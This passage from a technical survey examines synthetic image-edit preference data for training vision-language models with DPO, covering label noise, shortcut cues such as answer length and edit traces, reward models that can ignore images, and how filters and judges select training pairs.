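Text-DPO uses the same procedure as Image-DPO to make images and questions, but each pair contrasts a good and a bad answer to one image. A second version of Text-DPO, which damages the images in the same way as Image-DPO and keeps both answers, tests whether Image-DPO helps only because the model sees many blurred and altered pictures. With the hint, this version did no better than ordinary Text-DPO. It answered correctly for 186 of the 600 images, compared with 188 for ordinary Text-DPO and 205 for Image-DPO.

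Exposure to damaged images therefore does not explain the gain. But the control is at a disadvantage, because it rewards the model for giving the right answer even when the damage has hidden the evidence. The comparison also does not show how much the edited objects contributed, because Image-DPO also uses blurred and pixelated images.

Cambrian-8B, another open model, gained the most, rising from 8.67% to 20.83% with the hint. Before training, it had ignored the request for a one-word answer in 62% of cases. Luo and colleagues estimate that its accuracy would have been 47.92% if correct answers in the wrong form had counted. Some of the improvement may therefore come from shorter answers rather than better use of the image.

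The image-side loss in *mDPO* uses the difference between the logarithms of two probability ratios, but Luo and colleagues print it as the difference between the ratios themselves. This looks like a misprint, because the derivation in their appendix keeps the logarithms for two steps and then drops them in the last, with no operation that would remove them. Without the logarithms, the margin in the red cup example would fall only slightly, from 0.110 to 0.100. For a long answer the difference could be large. If training made such an answer 100 times as likely for the better image, this would add 0.46 to the margin with the logarithm and 10 without it. At a margin near 10 the loss is practically zero, so the model would learn almost nothing more from the pair. The team's released code should show which version they used.

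### V-DPO: replacing ordinary objects with strange ones

*V-DPO* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses several models to make its pairs. A vision-language model describes a photo and gives the position of each object. ChatGPT then proposes replacements that would make the scene strange, and has to explain why each is unexpected. For a photo of a couple cutting a cake, it suggests a pile of rocks, and a diffusion model repaints the area where the cake was. When the question is what the couple is cutting in the edited photo, "A pile of rocks" is the chosen answer and "A cake" is the rejected one. In a second kind of pair, the answer stays "A pile of rocks", and the edited photo is chosen over the original.

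Xie and colleagues acknowledge that flaws in the language model and the image generator can create a wide gap between generated and real images, which adds noise and bias to the data. They therefore filter the edited images using CLIPScore, which uses CLIP to measure how well an image fits a text. The filter compares each image with similar images and descriptions from the same procedure, and keeps it only if its own description fits it best and no other image fits that description better.

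A photo that still shows the cake will probably fail the filter, because other descriptions fit it better than the one with rocks. A photo with convincing rocks but a visible seam around them could easily pass, because CLIPScore measures whether the picture matches the words, not whether it looks like a photograph. The filter therefore helps more with failed edits than with the gap Xie and colleagues describe.

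The strange replacements also create a pattern, because the edited photo in these pairs always has the less likely object and that object is always the chosen answer. A model could learn to name the odder of two things whenever a photo looks repainted. For many questions it would not need the photo, because "a pile of rocks" is plainly the odder thing to cut with a kitchen knife. Implausibility makes the chosen answers here easy to spot, just as it made the false captions that Hsieh and colleagues studied easy to reject.

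To test the data, Xie and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on 5,000 synthetic pairs and, separately, on 5,000 pairs from RLHF-V, the collection with human corrections. With ordinary DPO, the synthetic pairs did better on a HallusionBench score that measures whether a model answers the same question correctly about different images. They raised the score from 13.19 to 21.97, while the human corrections raised it to 16.70. The human corrections did better on free descriptions. On the AMBER test, 36.4% of the original model's descriptions contained invented content, compared with 33.6% after training on the synthetic pairs and 27.3% after training on the human ones.

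The synthetic pairs also made the model more inclined to say "no". On POPE, which asks whether objects are present and has equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, the share of "yes" fell from 54.2% to 44.2%. With the human corrections, it fell only to 47.9%. Training on VaPR produced a similar swing toward "no" without any edited images, so the repainting may not be the cause. V-DPO's new loss, which rewards answers that depend on seeing the image, reduced the swing, leaving the share at 47.4%.

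None of these comparisons isolates the effect of editing, because the synthetic set includes contrasts between images and RLHF-V does not. Xie and colleagues designed the V-DPO data for unusual images, but training on it made almost no difference in a later test on such images. Luo and colleagues trained the same model with the V-DPO data and code, and it scored 29.50% on ViLP's contradicting images with the hint, compared with 29.67% before training.

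### HII-DPO: masking objects instead of repainting them

*HII-DPO* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids generated objects by covering up real ones. The object detector GroundingDINO looks for 80 common kinds of object in a photo. The procedure masks every detected object of one kind, then repeats the detection and masking until the detector finds no more of that kind. The model being trained then describes the masked photo ten times, and the team keeps the photo only if at least five descriptions mention the missing object. A bathroom with its sink covered is a typical case, because the rest of the room still suggests a sink.

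Both answers in a pair come from the model itself and describe the same masked photo. They begin with the same text and differ in one sentence. Only the rejected sentence names an object that the detector cannot find. Since the mask is present for both answers, it does not indicate which one is better.

On Object HalBench, a test with ordinary photos, the method reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions with an invented object from 52.7% to 4.0%. On the team's own set of masked photos, the share that mentioned the missing object fell from 68.6% to 18.8%. The large improvement on ordinary photos indicates that the model learned more than how to respond to masks.

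Yang and colleagues also tested the effect of incomplete edits, since a single round of masking often leaves parts of the object visible. A model trained on such photos hallucinated objects in 9.2% of descriptions on Object HalBench, compared with 4.0% with repeated masking. The choice of object mattered about as much. When the team masked objects at random instead of those the model tended to hallucinate, the rate was 9.3%.

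The weak point is the detector, which is used to select what to mask, check that it is gone and determine which sentences are true. If it misses a small cup, a sentence that correctly mentions the cup can be labeled as the rejected one. The rate of invented objects was 4.0% with the detector's confidence threshold at 0.35, but 7.2% at 0.25 and 9.3% at 0.45. According to Yang and colleagues, a low threshold lets in wrong labels, while a high one discards too many usable photos.

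Descriptions of the masks can also end up in the answers. In one published example, the trained model describes a tree trunk and says the black area around it creates "a striking contrast", apparently describing the mask as part of the scene.

### When the edited image is always the rejected one

Yang and colleagues also used the masked photos to add image-side pairs to the training data of SENTINEL, an earlier method. In these pairs, the original photo was always preferred and the masked photo always rejected. The rate of invented objects on Object HalBench fell further, from 5.5% with SENTINEL alone to 1.5%. But the model got worse at general tasks, with accuracy falling from 69.2% to 67.9% on ScienceQA, a set of science questions, and from 78.4% to 77.0% on VQAv2, a broad test of questions about photos.

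Yang and colleagues attribute this to how the loss handles long answers. If a description of a kitchen mentions ten things and the mask hides one, the description is still mostly true, but the loss lowers the probability of the entire text for the masked photo. They think the model gives shorter, less detailed answers as a result, and may also lose some general knowledge.

A shortcut could have the same effect, and this experiment cannot distinguish the two explanations. When the edited image is always the rejected one, the model can reduce the loss by detecting the edit and lowering the probability of any answer, without comparing the answer with the picture. Suppose it lowers the probability of every token by 10% whenever it detects a mask, a seam or a blur. For an answer of 20 tokens, the log probability then falls by 2.11. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is 0.211, and the loss drops from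 0.693 to 0.593. The shortcut works for every pair of that length, whatever the edit changed.

The blurred and pixelated images in Image-DPO provide the same cue, because the damaged image is always the rejected one. In V-DPO's image-side pairs, the edited photo is always preferred, so the cue marks the preferred image instead.

A developer can make this shortcut useless by training in both directions, as a method called S-VCO does. The edited photo gets its own correct answer, and a second pair marks the edited photo as the preferred one for that answer. A model that only becomes less confident about edited photos now has a margin of 0.211 on one pair and −0.211 on the other. Its average loss is 0.699, slightly worse than if it had learned nothing. But a model can still use the traces of editing to identify which of two answers is the new one, as with the smooth patch in the bowl photos.

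Results from Sun and colleagues suggest that edited photos can differ systematically from originals even after a check. Their test set has 594 pairs, and each model answers the same question about both photos in a pair. All four models that had not trained on the data did better on the edited photos than on the originals. The difference was small for Kimi-K3 (72.9% against 70.0%) but large for DeepSeek-V4.1 (79.6% against 54.4%).

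One possible reason is that a repainted object stands out from its surroundings. Another is that the edits were selected to be visible. The planner had to avoid tiny details, and a vision-language model had to confirm that each change was clear, while the details in the original photos did not have to meet either condition. In both cases, the new answer is easier to see than the old one. Checking pairs individually would not reveal this, because an obvious change would look like a successful edit.

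### What the generator fills in

Most editing instructions leave some details to the image generator. "Add a nurse beside the bed", for example, doesn't specify the nurse's age, sex, skin color or clothes. If the generator draws almost every nurse as a young woman, the data set repeats that pattern, and a model trained on it may call any nurse "she". As with the repeated bowls, no single picture is wrong, so neither CLIPScore nor GroundingDINO would flag the pattern.

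These projects measured stereotypes about objects in models that describe images, not in models that generate them. In the masked photos of Yang and colleagues, the objects that models most often hallucinated included boats at the waterfront, trains on railroads and sinks in bathrooms. A vision-language model with this bias that is used to check edits may reject a correct one because it still reports a sink that the editor has removed from a bathroom.

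The only measurement of the effect of realism is small, and it also comes from test images rather than preference pairs. The ViLP images of Luo and colleagues look like cartoons, so the team remade the images for 45 questions in a more realistic style. On the 90 contradicting images (two per question), the accuracy of four closed models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed the same or fell by up to 4.4 percentage points, or four images. If the effect is real, an artificial style makes unusual content easier to notice, and a model trained on artificial-looking edits would be trained on an easier version of the task.

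## What does a model learn from noisy or biased pairs?

Noise weakens the lesson that a model learns from its pairs, while bias can replace it with a different one.

### Randomly reversed labels

Suppose a developer makes a very large number of pairs, and a careless judge reverses the labels of a random share $e$ of them. Let $z$ be the model's margin in favor of the answer that is actually better. A correctly labeled pair has a loss of $-\log\sigma(z)$ and a reversed pair has a loss of $-\log\sigma(-z)$, so the average loss is

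$$L(z) = -(1-e)\log\sigma(z) - e\log\sigma(-z)$$

The slope of this function is $\sigma(z) - (1-e)$. It is zero where $\sigma(z) = 1-e$, which gives the margin with the lowest loss:

$$z^* = \log\frac{1-e}{e}$$

With clean labels, a larger margin always lowers the loss. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the loss is lowest at a margin of 2.20. There, each reversed pair has a weight of 0.9 and each correct pair a weight of 0.1, but there are nine correct pairs for every reversed one, so the two groups cancel out. As long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong, the best margin stays positive, so the model still learns the correct preference, but less strongly.

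| Labels reversed | Margin with the lowest loss | Initial push toward the better answer, relative to clean data | Chance that most of 20 labels are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | no limit | 100% | 0% |
| 10% | 2.20 | 80% | under 0.001% |
| 20% | 1.39 | 60% | 0.06% |
| 40% | 0.41 | 20% | 12.8% |

The third column follows because all pairs have equal weight at the start of training, so each reversed pair cancels one correct pair. For short answers, the slower start this causes probably matters more than the limit on the margin. With $\beta = 0.1$, reaching a margin of 2.20 requires the odds of the better answer against the worse one to grow by a factor of $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion. In the red cup example, they grew by a factor of four. In long answers, small changes to many tokens add up, so training can come much closer to the limit.

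Data sets are finite, which makes the effect of noise worse. A collection of 10,000 pairs may contain only 20 that teach the model to tell a bowl from a cup. The last column shows how often most of those 20 labels would be wrong by chance, in which case the model would learn the opposite lesson.

The derivation also assumes that the model cannot treat the reversed pairs separately. In practice, each photo usually comes with one label, and a model with billions of parameters can memorize the wrong answer for a particular kitchen photo. Reversed pairs also make up a growing share of the training as the weights of the correct pairs shrink.

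A model that averaged out the noise perfectly would still favor the better answer in each reversed pair, so its margins would reveal which pairs were reversed. In a text-only experiment in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), at most half of the pairs that looked reversed by their margins really were. Memorization would make the margins less reliable in this way, but so would a failure to learn well which answers are better.

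### Experiments with reversed labels

No published experiment seems to have flipped a known share of the labels in vision-language preference data and measured the effect on the trained model. *Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models via Noise-Aware Preference Optimization* says that researchers have paid little attention to making training robust to noise. The controlled results below come from text-only models, and the effects may be larger or smaller when the input includes images.

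The most detailed study is *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024). The researchers used DPO to train T5-Large, a model with 770 million parameters, to summarize Reddit posts and respond in dialogues. A model with 11 billion parameters determined which answer in each pair was better, and the researchers corrupted between 5% and 50% of these labels. The larger model then compared T5-Large's answers before and after preference training.

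Below a 30% noise rate, adding 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. The last column of the table also rises slowly at first and then steeply. Even with 45% of the labels wrong, the trained model won more than half of the comparisons.

When trained on completely random labels, the model won less than half of its comparisons. The derivation predicts a margin of zero in that case, so training should not have changed the original model. The decline suggests that the model fitted accidental patterns in the data, which is consistent with memorization.

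Gao and colleagues also tried noise that was more common when the two answers were close in quality, and noise from an inaccurate reward model. All kinds did similar harm at the same rate. But none depended on style or length, so this result does not extend to bias. Raising $\beta$ did not help either, probably because it restrains learning from correct pairs as well as reversed ones.

Newer models are also resilient to label noise. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) reversed 40% of the labels in a dialogue data set and trained Qwen-3-1.7B on it with DPO. GPT-5 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's in 62.0% of cases. Three human annotators judged 100 prompts and preferred the trained model's answers in 62.6% of cases.

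A model that is resilient to noisy labels can still lose considerable accuracy. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), the trained model ordered 63.63% of pairs correctly with the original labels and 55.23% with 40% of them reversed. Guessing would give 50%. *CompassDPO* (2026) and *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) both found ordinary DPO highly sensitive to reversals compared with losses designed for noisy labels, though each paper was promoting its own loss of this kind.

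The original labels in these experiments also contain errors. Gao and colleagues collected published estimates and concluded that 20–40% of the preference pairs used to train language models are noisy. *PLC-DPO* (2026) compared the AI-generated labels on 8,000 unaltered pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset with the preferences of an independent reward model, and the two differed on 22.9% of the pairs. If the reward model were always right, reversing 20% of the labels at random would raise the share of wrong labels to only 34%, because some reversals would correct existing errors. Experiments that count only the added noise therefore probably understate the total noise in the training data.

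*DeDPO* (2026) is closer to the vision-language setting, although its models generate images from text. With ordinary DPO, the quality score of Stable Diffusion 1.5 peaked at 21.82 with 8,000 synthetic pairs and fell to 21.69 with 98,000. Labels from the vision-language model Qwen matched human preferences in about 80% of pairs, and labels from CLIP in only about 50%, no better than guessing. If 20% of the labels were wrong at random, more pairs should still have helped, so a decline with labels as accurate as Qwen's would point to systematic errors or overfitting.

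The closest evidence for vision-language models comes from Wadhawan and colleagues, who made the near-random SIMA pairs. Training LLaVA-1.5-13B on those pairs lowered its NaturalBench score from 14.9 to 13.1, whereas training it on VaPR pairs for the same questions raised the score to 17.4.

### When style predicts the label better than content

Suppose the visible content points to the chosen answer in 80% of a set of synthetic pairs, and a failed edit or careless rewrite has made it misleading in the rest. Suppose also that the chosen answer is shorter in 95% of the pairs, and that the two cues go wrong independently.

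The derivation for reversed labels applies here too. For any group of pairs that the model can't tell apart, the best margin is the logarithm of the odds that the label favors a given answer. When cues are independent given the label, their log-odds add. Content has a weight of log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, and style has a weight of log(0.95/0.05), or 2.94.

Of every 100 pairs, the style and content cues disagree in 23. The style cue matches the preference label in 19 of those, and the content cue matches it in the other 4. A model that minimizes the loss on this data therefore follows style whenever the two conflict, with a margin of 2.94 − 1.39, or 1.56.

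The model fails when style no longer indicates which answer is better. If the better answer to a new question is equally likely to be the longer or the shorter one, the model still ranks them by length and orders only half of the pairs correctly, whereas it would have ordered 80% correctly using content alone.

If the developer raises the accuracy of the content cue from 80% to 90%, its weight rises to 2.20, but the model still follows style whenever the two cues conflict. At 95%, the two cues have equal weight.

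In real training, the model may favor style over image content even when both predict the preferred answer equally well. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li and colleagues argue that models learn easy cues first, and that an image contains so much detail that the relevant part is harder to learn than a pattern in the text. Text cues in real data can also be stronger than in this example. On POVID, the text-only accuracy of 99.5% corresponds to a weight of 5.29.

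A systematic pattern in the pairs can also change how much a model trusts images in general. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,834 pairs in which the chosen answer was true and the rejected answer followed false evidence in an image. The model then followed misleading images 38.15% of the time, down from 41.11%. But when text and image gave conflicting evidence, it relied much more on the text in one of the two input orders. Because the chosen answer never agreed with the image, the model could fit the pairs by distrusting images in general.

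### Reward models that can do without the image

The near-perfect text-only result on POVID shows that the label can be predicted from the wording alone, but a reward model with access to the image might not rely on the wording. Li and colleagues tested this by training reward models with images and removing the images only at test time. Accuracy fell by an average of just 2.8 percentage points, to 82.5% on VLFeedback, 98.8% on POVID and 84.3% on RLHF-V.

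These cues differ between collections. The chosen answer is usually the longer one in VLFeedback (59.8% of pairs) and RLHF-V (67.8%), but not in POVID. A reward model that learned from POVID to favor short answers would be wrong about most RLHF-V pairs if it relied on length alone. Li and colleagues' reward models averaged 91.4% accuracy on held-out pairs from the collection they were trained on, and 68.1% on pairs from the other two.

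To see whether text cues caused this drop, the team divided the unfamiliar pairs into those that a text-only reward model ranked correctly and those that it got wrong. The reward models with images were on average 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs that the text-only model got wrong. Some of these pairs may be harder, but when Li and colleagues trained new reward models with less weight on pairs that could be ranked from the text alone, accuracy on unfamiliar collections rose to 78.5%. Text cues therefore probably caused much of the failure.

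Such a reward model can make answers worse. Li and colleagues had InternVL2-8B write 64 answers to each question and used a reward model to select the best. On MM-Vet, a test of general abilities, the reward model trained on VLFeedback raised the score from 43.4 to 49.0, but the one trained on RLHF-V lowered it to 39.9. The one trained on POVID raised the MM-Vet score to 46.7 but lowered the LLaVA-in-the-Wild score from 73.3 to 69.6.

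Benchmarks for reward models may not reveal such differences. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) describes two small scoring modules on top of the same frozen Qwen3-VL model. Both learned to score original captions above artificially altered ones, but each trained on a different half of the alterations. The modules tied on a reward-model benchmark, yet one was 6.4 points better at judging hallucinations.

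### Training without the images

The margin in DPO can depend on the text in the same way. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PEA-DPO*, separate a model's preference between two answers into a part that exists without the image and a part that the image adds:

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m,q)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid m,q)} = \underbrace{\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid q)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid q)}}_{\text{text}} + \underbrace{\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m,q)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid q)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid m,q)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid q)}}_{\text{image}}$$

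In the red cup example, training changed the probabilities of "a red cup" and "a bowl" from 0.2 and 0.4 to 0.4 and 0.2. Suppose that without the photo the probabilities changed from 0.1 and 0.2 to 0.2 and 0.1. The text part then rose from −0.693 to 0.693, while the image part was zero before and after. The loss fell as it should, but the model would now favor "a red cup" for any photo.

In the *mDPO* experiment, Bunny-v1.0-3B scored about the same after training with and without the images, which suggests that something like this can happen. Wang and colleagues also found that training on more pairs did not improve ordinary DPO's results.

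Ordinary DPO helped Bunny little. It raised the model's MMHalBench score from 2.11 to 2.28 out of 6, but the share of descriptions with invented objects on Object HalBench rose from 43.0% to 44.3%. The full mDPO method, which adds the image-side loss and a term that keeps the chosen answer from becoming less likely, reached 2.96 and 27.0%. Without the image-side loss, the results were 2.36 and 40.3%, so most of the improvement depended on comparing images.

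This experiment used one small model, one collection of pairs and a short benchmark. It shows that the images added nothing measurable to the training, but it does not show that the trained model ignores images when it answers. The result also depends on the pairs. In *SymDPO* (2024), each prompt includes worked examples with images, and arbitrary symbols replace the answers so that the text alone is not enough. Removing the images significantly reduced performance.

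*RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* (Song, Yun and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that DPO can improve a model's use of images. The team trained models on 20,000 pairs, either with DPO or by ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen answers. In one comparison, DPO did better by 4.2 percentage points on questions about charts and text in images and by 2.4 points on other visual tasks, but its advantage was marginal on questions that depend mainly on knowledge. When the team detached the vision encoders and tested them on image classification, the DPO version was up to about two points more accurate than the fine-tuned one.

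*mDPO* compared DPO with and without images, so the comparison with fine-tuning does not directly contradict it. But the vision encoder could hardly have improved in this way without images to learn from. Song and colleagues also updated the whole model, including the encoder, while Wang and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights. DPO also improved with more data in the newer experiments. The *mDPO* result is therefore better read as a warning about particular data and training setups than as a general fact about DPO.

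Two 2026 papers support the warning, but less directly than their terms "context blindness" and "visual insensitivity" suggest. In *Context Blindness in DPO*, Ko, Park and colleagues (2026) gave models a photo with a helpful caption, then removed the caption. The margins hardly changed for DPO and two variants. Models whose margins changed more also hallucinated less. However, the models still had the photo, and the caption may have added little to it.

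Feng and colleagues compared LLaVA's representations of original photos with those of copies that had important parts masked, using 200 samples. The two sets largely overlapped both before and after DPO. This indicates that DPO did not fix the overlap, but it does not show that DPO caused it.

### Naming fewer objects

Preference training can also teach a model to mention fewer objects. A description that names fewer objects is less likely to include one that isn't in the image, so pairs that penalize invented objects can reward leaving objects out as well as recognizing them more accurately.

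*Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (Lee, 2026) measured this in four public versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B trained on preference pairs. Lee made the original model end its descriptions earlier, until it named the same share of the objects in the photos as each trained version. The table shows how much of the improvement these shorter descriptions reproduced without training, on two separate sets of 500 photos. The other columns cover only the first set.

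| Model | Object mentions that are invented | Real objects named | Improvement reproduced by stopping early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.39% | 80.5% | |
| RLAIF-V | 3.39% | 68.4% | 61%, 58% |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.90% | 65.1% | 77%, 61% |
| CSR | 5.49% | 66.0% | 86%, 74% |
| HA-DPO | 12.07% | 76.2% | too uncertain to estimate |

Some of RLAIF-V's improvement was real. When both models named the same share of real objects, RLAIF-V's rate of invented mentions was still 4.3 to 5.0 percentage points lower than the original model's. On AMBER, where RLAIF-V named almost as many objects as the original, stopping early reproduced only 20% of the improvement.

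The trained models named fewer objects, and not simply because they wrote less. RLAIF-V's descriptions averaged 93 words, compared with 90 for the original model, but named 2.2 kinds of object instead of 3.2. When Lee forced RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR to keep writing, they recovered only 2–9% of the loss in real objects named, and 94–96% of the additional mentions repeated objects already in the description.

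The image-side loss does not prevent the model from naming fewer objects. In the *mDPO* experiments, the share of objects that Bunny named on AMBER fell from 75.6% to 74.1% with ordinary DPO and to 67.4% with the full method. Wang and colleagues consider the decrease minor given the drop in hallucinations, but part of that drop may come from naming fewer objects.

Lee also tested a version of LLaVA trained on POVID. It named no fewer objects than the original, but its rate of invented mentions fell by only 0.72 percentage points, compared with 11.00 for RLAIF-V. We would expect such a small gain if the model had learned mainly to recognize the wording of POVID's rejected answers, but the two versions differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove it.

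## How do filters decide which pairs to keep, and how often are they right?

A filter can mistakenly keep a bad pair, such as one whose edited photo still shows the cup, or throw out a good one. The damage from each kind of mistake depends on how many pairs were bad to begin with.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 pairs and 20% of them are bad. The filter catches 70% of the bad pairs and wrongly drops 15% of the good ones. It therefore removes 1,400 of the 2,000 bad pairs, along with 1,200 of the 8,000 good ones. That leaves 7,400 pairs, of which 600, or 8.1%, are bad. If $b$ is the share of bad pairs at the start, $c$ the share of bad pairs caught and $d$ the share of good pairs dropped, then

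$$\text{bad share after filtering} = \frac{b(1-c)}{b(1-c) + (1-b)(1-d)}$$

The filter's recall, the share of bad pairs that it removes, is 70%. Its precision, the share of removed pairs that were bad, is 54% (1,400 of 2,600). When the filter is applied to another data set with the same kinds of error, its recall stays the same but its precision changes, as the table shows for the same filter and 10,000 pairs.

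| Bad pairs before | Pairs kept | Bad pairs after | Good pairs among those removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8,225 | 1.8% | 80% |
| 20% | 7,400 | 8.1% | 46% |
| 50% | 5,750 | 26.1% | 18% |

On fairly clean data, most of the pairs this filter discards are good. If the bad pairs have reversed labels, each one cancels one correct pair at the start of training. Filtering raises the surplus of correct pairs over reversed ones from 6,000 to 6,200 when 20% of pairs are bad, but lowers it from 9,000 to 7,925 when 5% are bad. The average pair improves in both cases, so filtering makes most sense for developers who can generate more pairs than the training budget allows them to use.

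Filters measure different things, so they miss different errors. The table uses the photo in which a bowl should replace a red cup.

| Type of filter | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Image-text similarity | How well the photo matches a description | A bowl that still has the cup's handle |
| Questions about the edited image | Whether a list of facts holds | A repainted laptop, if no question mentions the laptop |
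| Score from a judge | Quality on a scale | One serious fault among high marks |
| Agreement between judges | Whether several models reach the same verdict | A fault that all of them overlook |
| The training model's own probabilities | How likely the model finds each answer | A false answer that the model finds likely |
| Human review | What people notice in the pairs they check | Faults in the pairs they don't check |

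### Similarity scores

Similarity scores take little compute because they require no written explanation or second question. CLIPScore, which V-DPO uses to match photos with descriptions, can catch an edit that left the old object in place. It probably detects finer differences poorly, as CLIP's near-random labels in *DeDPO* suggest.

Other scores compare the photos before and after the edit. A common one, the structural similarity index (SSIM), equals 1 for identical images and falls as their patterns of light and dark diverge. *UnicEdit-10M* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a large collection of image edits, shows why developers can't rely on SSIM to discard "edits" that changed nothing. In one photo, an editor correctly added a small bottle, and the SSIM was 0.947. Three other photos showed no visible edit but scored lower, because the editor had shifted many pixels by amounts too small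 to notice. One of them scored only 0.324 because of a slight color fault. Any cutoff that removed these three photos would also remove the one with the bottle.

### Questions about the edited image

*SafetyPairs* checks a list of facts instead of using the single score. It edits unsafe photos to make them safe, for example by removing a weapon, so that each pair differs only in what makes the original unsafe. A language model reads a caption of the original photo and the editing instruction, works out which facts should change and which should stay the same, and writes about five yes-or-no questions with the expected answers. For the red cup, these might include "Is there a red cup beside the laptop?" (no), "Is there a bowl beside the laptop?" (yes) and "Is the laptop open?" (yes). GPT-4o then answers the questions from the edited photo, and *SafetyPairs* rejects the edit if any answer differs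 from the expected one. In a published example, the check caught an edit that had needlessly altered a flag.

The editor FLUX.1 Kontext makes four versions of each photo from the same instruction. If none passes, a language model writes a new instruction, up to three instructions in all. The team then looked at the edits that had passed.

| Stage | Share of the previous stage | Share of all edits |
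|---|---|---|
| Edits made | | 100% |
| Edits that pass every question | 28% | 28% |
| Edits that the team also accepts | 77% | 22% |

The filter rejected 72% of the candidate edits, but a human check caught errors in 23% of those that passed, which is a high rate for such a selective filter. The finished benchmark has 1,510 pairs.

The paper counts that 72% as failed edits, but reports no human check of the rejected images. Some were probably fine, because every answer must match, so a single mistake by GPT-4o can reject a good edit. If GPT-4o answers each of five questions correctly 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, a perfect edit passes 77% of the time (0.95⁵). At 90% accuracy, it passes 59% of the time.

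The same rule rejects most edits with a fault that one of the questions covers. At 95% accuracy, an edit with one such fault passes only if GPT-4o gets that question wrong and the other four right, which happens about 4% of the time. If no question covers the fault, though, the edit passes as often as a perfect one. Gaps in the questions may therefore explain many of the wrong edits that got through.

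Repeated attempts make false passes more likely. With four versions of each of three instructions, a photo gets up to 12 attempts. If the editor fails all 12 times and each failure has a 4% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 39%.

The questions are deliberately simple because vision-language models are bad at judging directly whether an image is safe. When the team gave GPT-4o the full safety policy and asked whether each image in the finished benchmark complied, it was right 63.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The most common error among the models tested was to call both images in a pair safe. A filter that asked directly whether the edited photo was safe would therefore have passed many photos that still showed the weapon.

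Breaking a hard question into parts helps only if the judge can answer the parts. Wang and colleagues at Princeton found that Qwen3-VL 32B misread most of the rare layouts they tested it on, so as a judge it would probably reject more than half of the correct edits that involve such layouts.

### Scores from a judge

A judge can also rate an edit or an answer on a scale, and the developer keeps whatever scores above a cutoff. The score depends on how the judge combines different qualities. Ye and colleagues describe a case where the instruction was to add a woman to the left of a man in white, but the editor replaced the man. A widely used scoring method gave the edit 9 out of 10 for both consistency with the instruction and quality.

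Ye and colleagues therefore score the unedited parts of the picture separately. Their judge, GPT-4.1, gave the same edit 10 for following the instruction, 7 for preserving the rest of the picture and 9 for quality. They combine the scores with a geometric mean, here 8.6, so a filter with a cutoff of 8 would still keep the edit even though a man had disappeared from the photo.

*CameraEditor* (2026), a system for changing the camera angle of a photo, uses a stricter rule to select its training images. A vision-language model rates each image pair on five criteria, including clarity and coherence, and the lowest rating caps the total. Under that rule, the photo with the missing man would score no more than 7. As with the five questions, the drawback is that each added criterion gives the judge another chance to reject a good example by mistake.

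Judges that compare two answers may also favor an answer because of its position. For example, a judge might pick the first answer in 20% of pairs regardless of content and be right about 85% of the others. If the better answer were equally likely to come first or second, the judge would be right 78% of the time. Its measured accuracy would be 88% if the better answer always came first, and 68% if it always came second.

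This produces random noise if the developer shuffles the order of the answers. If the developer always lists the rewritten answer first, it produces bias, because every rewritten answer gets the same advantage and the model in training can learn to prefer whatever style the rewriting produced. Another remedy is to run the judge twice, with the order reversed the second time, and drop the pairs on which its two verdicts differ. In this example, that would remove the 20% of pairs decided by position and leave labels that are 85% correct, but it would take twice as many judge calls.

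### Reward models that choose the best and the worst

Some filters pick the best of several candidates instead of applying a cutoff. *Synth-Align* (Wijaya, Nguyen and Cheung, 2024) built about 9,000 pairs this way, entirely from generated images. GPT-4 writes a description of a scene, and Stable Diffusion draws it four times with different settings. ImageReward, a model trained on human ratings of generated pictures, scores the four images, and the highest-scoring one is kept. For a description of an elderly couple feeding ducks, the best image scored 2.23, and the worst, in which the couple seemed to be standing in the water, scored −0.18.

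GPT-4o then uses the original description to write a question about the image, and several open vision-language models answer it. A second reward model scores the answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring answer becomes the rejected one.

This second reward model is built on Llama 3, a language model that cannot process images, and the paper's formula for the score takes only the answer as input. The reward model can detect that an answer rambles or contradicts itself, but it can't check the answer against the image. In one published pair, the question is how the lines and blue-green glaze of a vase imitate ocean waves. Both answers say that they do, and the rejected one is mainly more repetitive, so training on a pair like this teaches style. If the better-written answer had invented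 a detail, the filter could not have detected it.

Choosing the best of four images also means keeping one even when none matches the description, so GPT-4o may write a question about something the picture doesn't show.

### Agreement between judges

A developer who doubts one judge can use several and keep only the pairs on which they agree. If two judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of pairs and are right about 94% of those. The filter discards the other 32%. The gain in accuracy shrinks if the judges tend to make the same mistakes and disappears if their mistakes are identical.

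The measurements in *Synth-Align* suggest that models that judge images can disagree widely. Wijaya and colleagues had ImageReward and two image-text similarity models, CLIP and BLIP, each pick the best of the four images for a description.

| Judges | Same image picked as best | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward and CLIP | 36.8% | 25% |
| ImageReward and BLIP | 31.8% | 25% |
| CLIP and BLIP | 28.6% | 25% |
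| All three | 11.8% | 6.25% |

Random picks would have overlapped nearly as much, though Wijaya and colleagues describe this overlap as significant. Some disagreement is harmless because the four images often differ little in quality. For example, ImageReward scored two of the images for a train on a bridge 2.08 and 2.15. Still, a filter that required all three judges to agree would have discarded nearly nine in ten descriptions.

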